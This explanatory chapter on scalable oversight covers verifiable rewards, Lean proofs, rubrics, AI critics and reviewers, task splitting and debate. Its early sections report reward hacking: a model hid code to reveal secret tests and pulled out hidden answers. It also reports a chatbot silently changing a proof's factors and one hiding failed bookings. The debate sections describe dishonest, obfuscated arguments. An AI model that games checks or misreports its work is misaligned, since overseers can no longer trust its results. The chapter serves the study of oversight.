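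METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

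| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Excluding the attempts doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

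An automatic reward used in training counts cheating as success, as the table's last row does. It rewards any exploit that nobody has noticed, which makes the exploit more common. To score cheats as failures, someone has to decide what the task allowed and catch the model breaking the rules. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

A model can also pass the tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's later history, which allowed its program to pass.

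### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematical proof offers the strictest check available. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to verify every step, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, which a computer can check. For the others, somebody has to read the argument and decide whether it holds. OpenAI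 had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such research-level proofs are hard to judge without experts.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, claims and a citation. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with noticing the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

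Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but this counts only what people noticed in the first day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. The proofs are also slow to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

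Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check that the statement expresses what its author meant. Suppose someone means to state a theorem about numbers above 2 but types a condition that no number can meet, such as being above 2 and below 1. Any conclusion then follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it. To catch such a mistake, people have to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, which is still far less reading than the whole proof.

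A written proof and its Lean version can also differ. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this version, but the written proof was still wrong.

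Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, its September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. At one step the written paper states an estimate that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs five. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader can then trust the theorem, provided the formal statement is right, but shouldn't rely on the paper's intermediate steps without checking them.

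A later result is disputed over what it proves. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and described this as part of another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by a fierce critic of the announcement, objects that OpenAI proved a weak kind of existence, which the official problem description excludes unless it comes with further properties. If the critic is right, the Lean proof could be flawless and still not settle that part of the problem. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that outside assessments of the proof had mainly checked that the Lean version agreed with the written claims. Those assessments would not answer the critic's objection that the claims don't match the prize problem.

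The risk grows when one model writes both the statement and the proof. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model itself translated each argument into Lean. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepted its work could learn to state something easier than the intended theorem. Developers can prevent this by having people settle the formal statement before training starts and letting the model write only the proof.

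### Grading open-ended work against written criteria

Most requests to an assistant have no stored answer or formal statement to check a response against. In 2025 several groups tried to extend the method to these requests with rubrics, which are written grading criteria. Someone lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain, and a language model judges which of those items an answer includes.

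Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A set of criteria might give an answer 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for suggesting a safer painkiller and 2 for asking which blood thinner the user takes, and subtract 8 for telling the user to stop the blood thinner. The reward is the total divided by the 10 points available. An answer that gives the warning and suggests paracetamol, but doesn't ask about the blood thinner, earns 0.8.

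OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models with this kind of scoring, using more than 48,000 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used criteria to train models in medicine and science. Language models wrote most of these criteria with the help of reference answers. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the best version of this method scored up to 28% higher than training on a language model's single overall rating of each answer. That is encouraging, but HealthBench also has a language model judge answers against criteria, so a model that had merely learned to satisfy such a judge would also score well.

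Criteria make the reward more consistent, but it still depends on opinion, because people or models decide what to list and a model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It is easy to confirm that an answer mentions bleeding but much harder to confirm that everything it says about bleeding is true. In the ibuprofen example, an answer could earn all 10 points and also recommend a dangerous dose of paracetamol, because no criterion covers the dose. A model could learn to exploit that gap during training, as models learn to exploit gaps in a reward model.

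By February 2026, OpenAI was also endorsing human grading for some of its own tests. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, it recommends GDPval, a test of professional tasks, as a better approach to evaluation. Specialists write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources, which is a problem for training because a model may need grades for millions of attempts.

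### Choosing an outcome to reward

Before replacing raters with an outcome that can be checked, a developer should ask whether that outcome is what people want, whether it will be known soon enough to use in training, and whether the system can achieve it in a way people don't want.

In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot that booked travel learned to hide failed bookings. A developer could reward such an assistant only if the airline's records contain a reservation. The reservation could be for the wrong day, so the check should also compare the date, passenger and price with the request. The record appears within seconds, soon enough for training. But if an unpaid reservation counts, the assistant can earn the reward by making one and letting it lapse. The developer should check again after payment and prevent the assistant from editing the records.

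An outcome that arrives too late to guide a decision can still be used for training. If a bank takes two days to confirm that it sent a message, the confirmation comes too late to help a spam filter decide whether to deliver the message, but the filter can still learn from it.

Unwanted ways of passing the checks are the hardest to rule out, because the developer can block only those that somebody has thought of. One safeguard is a second set of checks that training never uses. If the model passes more and more of the training checks but no more of the second set, it is probably learning to pass checks instead of doing the work. This comparison would expose the faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' study. Both sets can share a fault, though, so someone should also read a sample of the attempts that earned the highest rewards.

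Some answers can't be checked against outcomes soon enough to train a model. If a patient asks whether to take a drug for the next twenty years, the outcome that matters may not be known for decades, and an earlier sign, such as a blood test, may not predict it. The developer then still has to rely on people's judgment of the advice.

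## Giving labellers AI critiques and smaller tasks

A developer can't wait twenty years to find out whether advice about a drug was good, but it can make the advice easier to judge. An AI model can point out possible faults before the labeller judges the advice, or the developer can divide the advice into parts small enough for the labeller to check. Both methods assume that judging work is easier than producing it.

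### Is judging easier than producing?

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* argues for this assumption. Leike, then at OpenAI, points out that shoppers can compare two smartphones without knowing how to build one. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where he estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review. Yet separate committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

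That figure is not very impressive, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly because both would reject most papers. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since reviewers can make the same mistake. The committees agreed more often (94%) on accepting the papers good enough for a talk, which suggests that very good work is easier to recognise.

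Leike also gives examples where judging something is harder than producing it. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Shoppers can't tell what a food supplement contains without a laboratory, and sellers sell many poor ones. Work designed to mislead is even harder to judge. An AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Leike thinks that when code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

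Judging is also hard when the judge doesn't know what to look for. Someone who checks a pension plan's fees and returns but forgets inflation may approve a bad plan, and thinking to check for inflation may take as much knowledge as writing a good plan.

The assumption therefore holds for some tasks and not others, and whether it holds can depend on the judge's tools. A scammer can forge a bank's email in minutes and many recipients will believe it, but a recipient who phones the bank can find out almost as quickly whether the email is real. Leike needs the assumption to hold only for research on making AI safe, which he wants AI systems to produce and people to check. He admits that his examples from other fields don't prove that it holds there.

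### From a list of faults to a label

A critique is an AI-written list of possible faults in an output, which the labeller reads before rating the output. After an assistant answers a request, a critic, which may be another copy of the same model, reads both, quotes the doubtful passages and explains the possible fault in each. The labeller checks these criticisms, dismisses the false ones, looks for anything the critic missed and rates the answer. The developer uses the rating to train the reward model, as with an unaided rating, and the improved assistant can serve as the critic in the next round.

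One program in OpenAI's tests was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether a file's location started with those letters. The critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check. A labeller might never think of this, but can confirm it in a minute.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained a model to criticise answers, and the results encouraged Leike. People found 50% more flaws with the model's help, although the task wasn't hard for them and the model was no better at it than they were. Leike suggests that the labellers may not have been very careful, or that even a mediocre model is good at noticing random flaws. If carelessness was the reason, the result is little evidence of whether critiques help with flaws that careful people can't see.

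OpenAI tried critiques on the data it used to train ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and explained each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then rated several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

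CriticGPT therefore also learned from human labels, but its labellers, unlike ordinary raters, knew about at least one real fault in each altered program, so they were less likely to be fooled by a fluent critique that missed it. When McAleese and colleagues left the altered programs out of the training data, the critics became much worse.

For comparison, the researchers asked contractors to write critiques. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python and took about fifty minutes per program, but CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs. The researchers also tested CriticGPT on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier labeller had noticed. On those, contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by people with CriticGPT's help to critiques by unaided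 people 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented faults and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with it fell in between, because they deleted some of its false complaints. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says that labellers sometimes made mistakes after reading about an invented fault.

A longer list is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had the critic write 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

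reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

where c sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises three passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With c at 0.2 the shorter one wins by 2.6 to 2.4, and with c at 0.5 the longer one wins by 3.9 to 3.5. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best labels for training, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole of RLHF for each one.

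They also ran a critic over answers of all kinds, mostly not code, that a labeller had called flawless. When it reported a problem, another person reread the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique led them to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison overstates how much the critic helps people judge an answer, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, though flagging answers to reread is itself useful.

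Critiques didn't significantly help contractors judge harder code. The contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to problems this hard, but the critic had only one try at reviewing each solution. They suspect that a critic would need more computing power to find the bugs in such solutions.

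McAleese and colleagues did not test whether an assistant trained on labels made with AI critiques would write better code. They point out that critics could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. Labellers who read the same false criticism may all mark down the same good answer, so a systematic error would replace their scattered, careless mistakes.

### AI reviewers in daily use

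By late 2025 an AI model was reviewing every change to OpenAI's own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT was unsuitable because it was designed for simpler tasks. The newer reviewer can read the rest of the codebase and run programs, which helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

The company deliberately lets this reviewer miss some bugs, because engineers stop reading a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues want it to make the comments with the highest value of

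P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of an engineer's time later, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 60% chance of being right saves 18 minutes on average. At 25% it loses 10 minutes, so the reviewer should withhold it. During training, catching mistakes matters more than avoiding false alarms because no engineer has to read the comments, so the automatic checks can be oversensitive.

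Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a programmer may ignore a correct comment that seems unimportant. Anthropic uses a different measure for its own reviewer and says engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, according to InfoQ (2026). That figure may leave out some false alarms, because an engineer who ignores one without marking it leaves no record, much like an email user who never opens the spam folder.

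Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with AI review. Changes of more than 1,000 lines produced 7.5 findings on average, compared with 0.5 for those under 50 lines. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic found that its AI reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs.

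Increasingly, the model that writes code also reviews it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Jason Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* calls Claude the main reviewer as well, though engineers still give the final approval. At OpenAI, the writer and the reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. If a model doesn't recognise some kind of bug, it may write that bug and then miss it in review.

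Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of this by comparing the reviewer's comments on AI-written and human-written code. Developers acted on 46% of the comments on changes written entirely by AI and 53% of those on human-written changes. The researchers conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on AI-written code. But when they gave it less computing power, its ability to catch known bugs fell faster in AI-written code. The comparison also can't reveal bugs that neither the reviewer nor anyone else has found. The researchers warn that teams may start to treat a review without complaints as a guarantee.

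### Combining people's verdicts with the machine's

Some labellers now work alongside an AI system that is better at the task than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied how to combine the two. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model was factually accurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

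The AI's verdicts matched labels from more reliable human raters 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. The researchers therefore accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was higher and sent the rest to people, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

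The gain is small because people judged only about 15% of the sentences, so an advantage of 10.8 points on those adds 1.6 points overall. That estimate may be slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to report the result. However, other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

Routing by confidence can't catch a mistake that the AI makes every time. If the AI relies on the same false web page in all 50 attempts, its confidence is 100% and no person sees the sentence. A developer should also send people a random sample of the confident cases.

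The researchers then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results and quoted evidence, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, the help did not lower their accuracy (64.0% with it and 61.5% without, a difference that could be chance). With the evidence, majority votes and the same routing, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

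Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, with accuracy of up to 86%. When it was wrong, they did worse than they would have alone. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that persuasive explanations may lead a rater to defer to the assistant every time. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing it.

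The kind of help that worked best at first was no longer best in a later round, when the same pool of raters had more practice. Unaided individuals were now right 82.7% of the time. The evidence no longer helped raters on the uncertain sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant on new labellers should test it again once they have more practice.

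A broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Voudouris, Africa and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It covered 35,613 judgments from 416 people across eight datasets. People who received the help being tested corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. On average, combining separate human and AI verdicts was little more accurate than using the better of the two alone.

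Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much an AI helps labellers. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a labeller working alone is right 75% of the time. If the labeller simply copies the AI, their accuracy rises to 90%, but they no longer correct any of its mistakes. Training on those labels is the same as training on the AI's own verdicts, only more expensive. A developer should measure how often labellers overrule the AI when it is wrong and how often they do so when it is right.

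### Splitting a task into parts people can judge

A labeller who is given critiques still has to judge the whole answer. If it is too long or technical, the developer can split the task. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues proposed doing this through iterated amplification. Suppose the question is whether the evidence supports taking a drug for twenty years. A person divides it into smaller questions, such as how long each trial lasted and how many patients dropped out, and has copies of an AI model answer them. The person combines the answers into a conclusion, and the developer trains the model to reach that conclusion directly. In the next round, the improved model answers the smaller questions, so the person can ask harder ones.

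If the person asks five questions each time, a conclusion draws on five smaller answers in the first round, 25 in the second and 125 in the third. Nobody has to understand all 125, but the model can learn a false answer in an early round, and the person may not recognise it when it later forms part of a larger answer.

In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed a related method called recursive reward modelling, in which people rate a model's work with the help of other models. For the drug advice, one helper could summarise the trials and another could check the doses against the sources. The developer trains each helper on people's ratings of its own smaller job, and still simpler helpers can assist with those ratings if necessary. In a later essay, Leike says that this method, unlike amplification by imitation, relies on judging work being easier than producing it, so it fails where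 judging isn't easier. McAleese and colleagues describe critiques as the first step of recursive reward modelling, and say they don't know whether further steps would work.

Wu and colleagues (2021) split up the task of summarising a book by having a model summarise short sections, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. A labeller can judge a chapter summary against the summaries of its sections in a few minutes, without reading the chapter. But the labeller can't notice what the section summaries left out. For example, a detective novel may mention a locked window on page 20 that solves the murder on page 300. If the first summary drops the window as unimportant, every later summary can be faithful to the text it summarises, and the summary of the book will still not explain how the detective solved the murder.

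Small errors also add up. Suppose a labeller judges each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, and a mistake on one part makes a mistake on another no more likely. The chance that all 20 judgments are correct is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

With 100 parts, the chance of judging them all correctly is only 13%. To judge all 20 correctly 95% of the time, the labeller would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each part. A majority vote of three independent labellers on every part would raise the chance of judging all 20 correctly to about 98%. The vote helps much less if labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

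The damage done by one wrong judgment depends on the task. Accepting one false step can ruin a proof's conclusion, but one poor sentence in a book summary may hardly matter. When a labeller looks for bugs, splitting the program into parts mostly causes false alarms. A labeller who judges each part correctly 98% of the time will almost always catch a single faulty part, but has a 33% chance of rejecting at least one part of a program whose 20 parts are all sound. Checking only the rejected parts again would remove most of these false alarms, at a small risk of approving a real bug.

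### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A difficult medical case may need knowledge from several fields, and perhaps no single specialist can name the disease. A cardiologist can still rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such answers.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with one specialist for each option. For each question, the developer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong option. The formula below depends on this random choice and would not hold if the developer sent the cardiologist only the patients with chest pain.

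Suppose there are K options and the AI is right with probability A. The specialist has ruled out one of the K − 1 wrong options at random, so a wrong answer from the AI has a 1/(K − 1) chance of being the option ruled out. The AI therefore chooses the rejected option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1). If q is the share of rejected options that the AI avoided, then

estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

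For 400 questions with four options each, about 100 specialists say yes and 300 say no, and nobody has to know the correct answer to any of those 300 questions. If the AI avoided the rejected option on 270 of them, q is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A rejection tells the developer less than a correct answer does. To match the precision of n correct answers, the developer needs

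n × (1 + (K − 2)/A)

rejections. With four options and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 3.9 rejections for each correct answer, and with ten options it is about 12.4. In the example, the 300 rejections give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points and the 100 correct answers give one of 4.6. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, which brings the standard error down to 3.4 points.

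The specialists have to be reliable, because the formula magnifies their mistakes. If they wrongly reject the correct answer on another nine questions that the AI got right, the AI appears to have avoided only 261 of 300 rejected options, and its estimated accuracy falls from 70% to 61%. With ten options, the same share of mistakes would lower the estimate by 27 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as a training signal. A search procedure tried different designs for an AI agent and kept those with the highest estimated accuracy, and the resulting agents did better on the task. The method can't help if the right answer isn't among the options, or if the patient has two diseases at once.

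### Tasks that do not split

Labellers who each check one part of a task can miss faults in how the parts fit together. If one half of a program calculates a distance in miles and the other half expects kilometres, labellers can each approve their half even though the program doesn't work. Similarly, a fraudster posing as a supplier might introduce himself in one email, send a normal invoice in another and give new bank details in a third. Each email looks harmless on its own. OpenAI designed CriticGPT to criticise one passage at a time, and listed mistakes spread over many parts of an answer as a limitation. A developer can add a check on how the parts fit together, but someone has to know which connections matter.

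Other work can't be divided into smaller tasks without losing what labellers need to judge. A reader can approve every paragraph of an essay whose overall argument reaches no conclusion. Someone who divides the evaluation of a new scientific idea into smaller questions may base them on old assumptions, and the labellers will then reject the idea because it doesn't answer those questions.

Splitting also fails when the model can't break its own reasoning into steps. Leike discusses an AI system that is good at predicting how a drug will affect the body but can't explain its predictions. People can't check reasons it doesn't give, and a trial may end before a slow side effect appears. He answers that a helper can at least point out the missing evidence, and that people should then reject the work even though it may be right. Rejecting it is safer than approving it, but patients would go without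 a drug that might have helped them.

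## Having AI systems argue before a human judge

When a piece of work is too long to check and loses something if split up, a labeller may still be able to settle one small disagreement about it. Debate uses this idea. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument. A judge who knows less than either system then rules on the point still in dispute. Unlike a critique, which only lists possible faults, a debate lets the other side answer them.

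*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict serves as the label, and the winner's gain equals the loser's loss. The same model can learn by arguing both sides. People don't have to judge every debate, because a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without holding a debate.

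### From a whole email to one hyphen

Suppose a bookkeeper receives an email that appears to be from a supplier, Harbour Paper, with new bank details and a link for confirming them. The bookkeeper can't read the technical record of where the message came from, doesn't know who runs the linked site and sees nothing odd in the wording. One AI system argues that the email is a fraud, and another that it is genuine.

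The first system objects that the link leads to a site the supplier doesn't own. The second replies that many small firms use an outside billing service, and that an automatic check confirmed the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. The first accepts that the message came from that domain but says the domain is wrong. It has "harbour-paper" with a hyphen, while the supplier's earlier invoices came from "harbourpaper". The bookkeeper now only has to check the sender's address on an old invoice.

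If the second system replies that the supplier has changed its domain, the bookkeeper can call the phone number on the old invoice. The debate stops when neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind, without anyone having decided whether the wording is suspicious or who owns the billing site.

Irving and colleagues intended debates to be this narrow. A debater can win by refuting a single claim, even if the opponent's other claims are good, because the judge would otherwise have to weigh the whole case. The researchers warn that judges may find this rule unnatural and be tempted to keep believing a debater who made a misleading point along with a moving one.

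The bookkeeper could settle the dispute only because neither system could forge the old invoice. Debate needs some evidence of this kind. As Irving and colleagues point out, two debaters can't usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

### What a judge could decide in theory

The best-known argument for debate is a theorem that a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. Polynomial time means the number of steps the judge needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Play is optimal when neither debater could do better by arguing differently.

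A judge alone can answer only questions that are easy to work out. If an AI system proposes solutions, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second system that attacks the proposal extends the range again, and so does each further reply. If the number of replies can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the range reaches PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. If a debater gives a false figure for the number of primes below a billion, the opponent asks for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the false total, at least one of them is also false, and the opponent picks that half to split next. After about 30 halvings, the two sides disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number to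 find that the claim about a billion numbers was wrong.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best argument. It replaces the human judge with a procedure free of fatigue, misunderstanding and bias towards existing beliefs. To use the result with real systems, a developer must also assume that training brings the debaters close to optimal play, that they are about equally strong, and that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether these conditions hold.

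"AI safety via debate" tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two other programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

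These figures depend on making the liar name its false digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side's success with six pixels fell to 74.4%. A liar that can change its answer has many more ways to avoid being refuted, so debaters should have to commit to an answer before they start.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent must know which half of the range contains the false figure, but real debaters have limited computing power and may not know. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then splits the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the opponent has to name a range that does, and no known method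 can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough.

If the honest debater can only guess which of ten ranges contains the flaw, and must guess right three rounds in a row, it finds the flaw once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a step that is correct.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument for a wrong answer, with a fatal error somewhere that an equally competent opponent can't locate. The problem came out of work at OpenAI on how evaluators can get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators don't know, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. In a 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano reported that people debating physics problems could make such arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

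The judge can't reject arguments just because they are long and complicated, since honest ones often are too. The judge also can't side with whoever says "there must be a mistake in there somewhere", because a dishonest debater can say that about a correct argument.

One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that under rules of this kind, the side with the correct answer can expect the higher payoff even when its computing power is limited. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could judge may be far too long to write down, even when the AI system's own calculation is short. For a large change to a program, the debater would need to document every line well enough to answer any objection in advance.

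### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into parts. The other, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks one part and claims that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That part becomes the next claim to break down, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge rules on the small claim that remains.

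If the prover said that the last probability was too low, it earns

outcome − probability

where the outcome is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if not. If the prover said the probability was too high, the sign is reversed. The estimator gets the opposite amount.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers an argument with five parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor its opponent, the estimator, can tell which. The estimator rates each part as 80% likely to be true. It can still call the whole argument false, because it predicts that exactly one part is false. To gain from disputing these ratings, the prover has to show that one is wrong. If it picks a part at random and says 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 four times in five and loses 0.8 once in five, which averages to zero. The prover also earns an initial reward for agreement between its answer and the estimator's forecast,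 but this reward is small when the estimator considers the answer false. Confusing the estimator therefore earns the prover nothing, because the prover is equally confused.

The same rule can hurt an honest prover. An estimator could express a little doubt about every part of a sound argument, and if the conclusion needs all the parts, these small doubts add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. If each part has at most a probability ε of changing from true to false or the reverse, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

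ρ × ε

where ρ should be a small number.

Their example is whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. Fifty of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and if all 200 were equally likely to be among the fifty, each would have a one in four chance of being wrong. Here ρ is 4, so a 5% doubt about each study can put at most a 20% doubt on the conclusion. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could put as much as a 100% doubt on the conclusion.

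An honest prover that has only unstable arguments will lose, and the judge will reject a correct answer. A dishonest prover gains nothing from instability, so the condition affects the method's usefulness but not its safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and debate only the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

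Stability also affects how much training is needed. The number of debates needed before the reward provides a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and a million when ρ is 100. The prover must also divide each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on the estimator's computing power grows more than eightfold with each additional part.

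These results are theoretical. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but it builds that estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Nobody knows whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability in a way that didn't support the proof.

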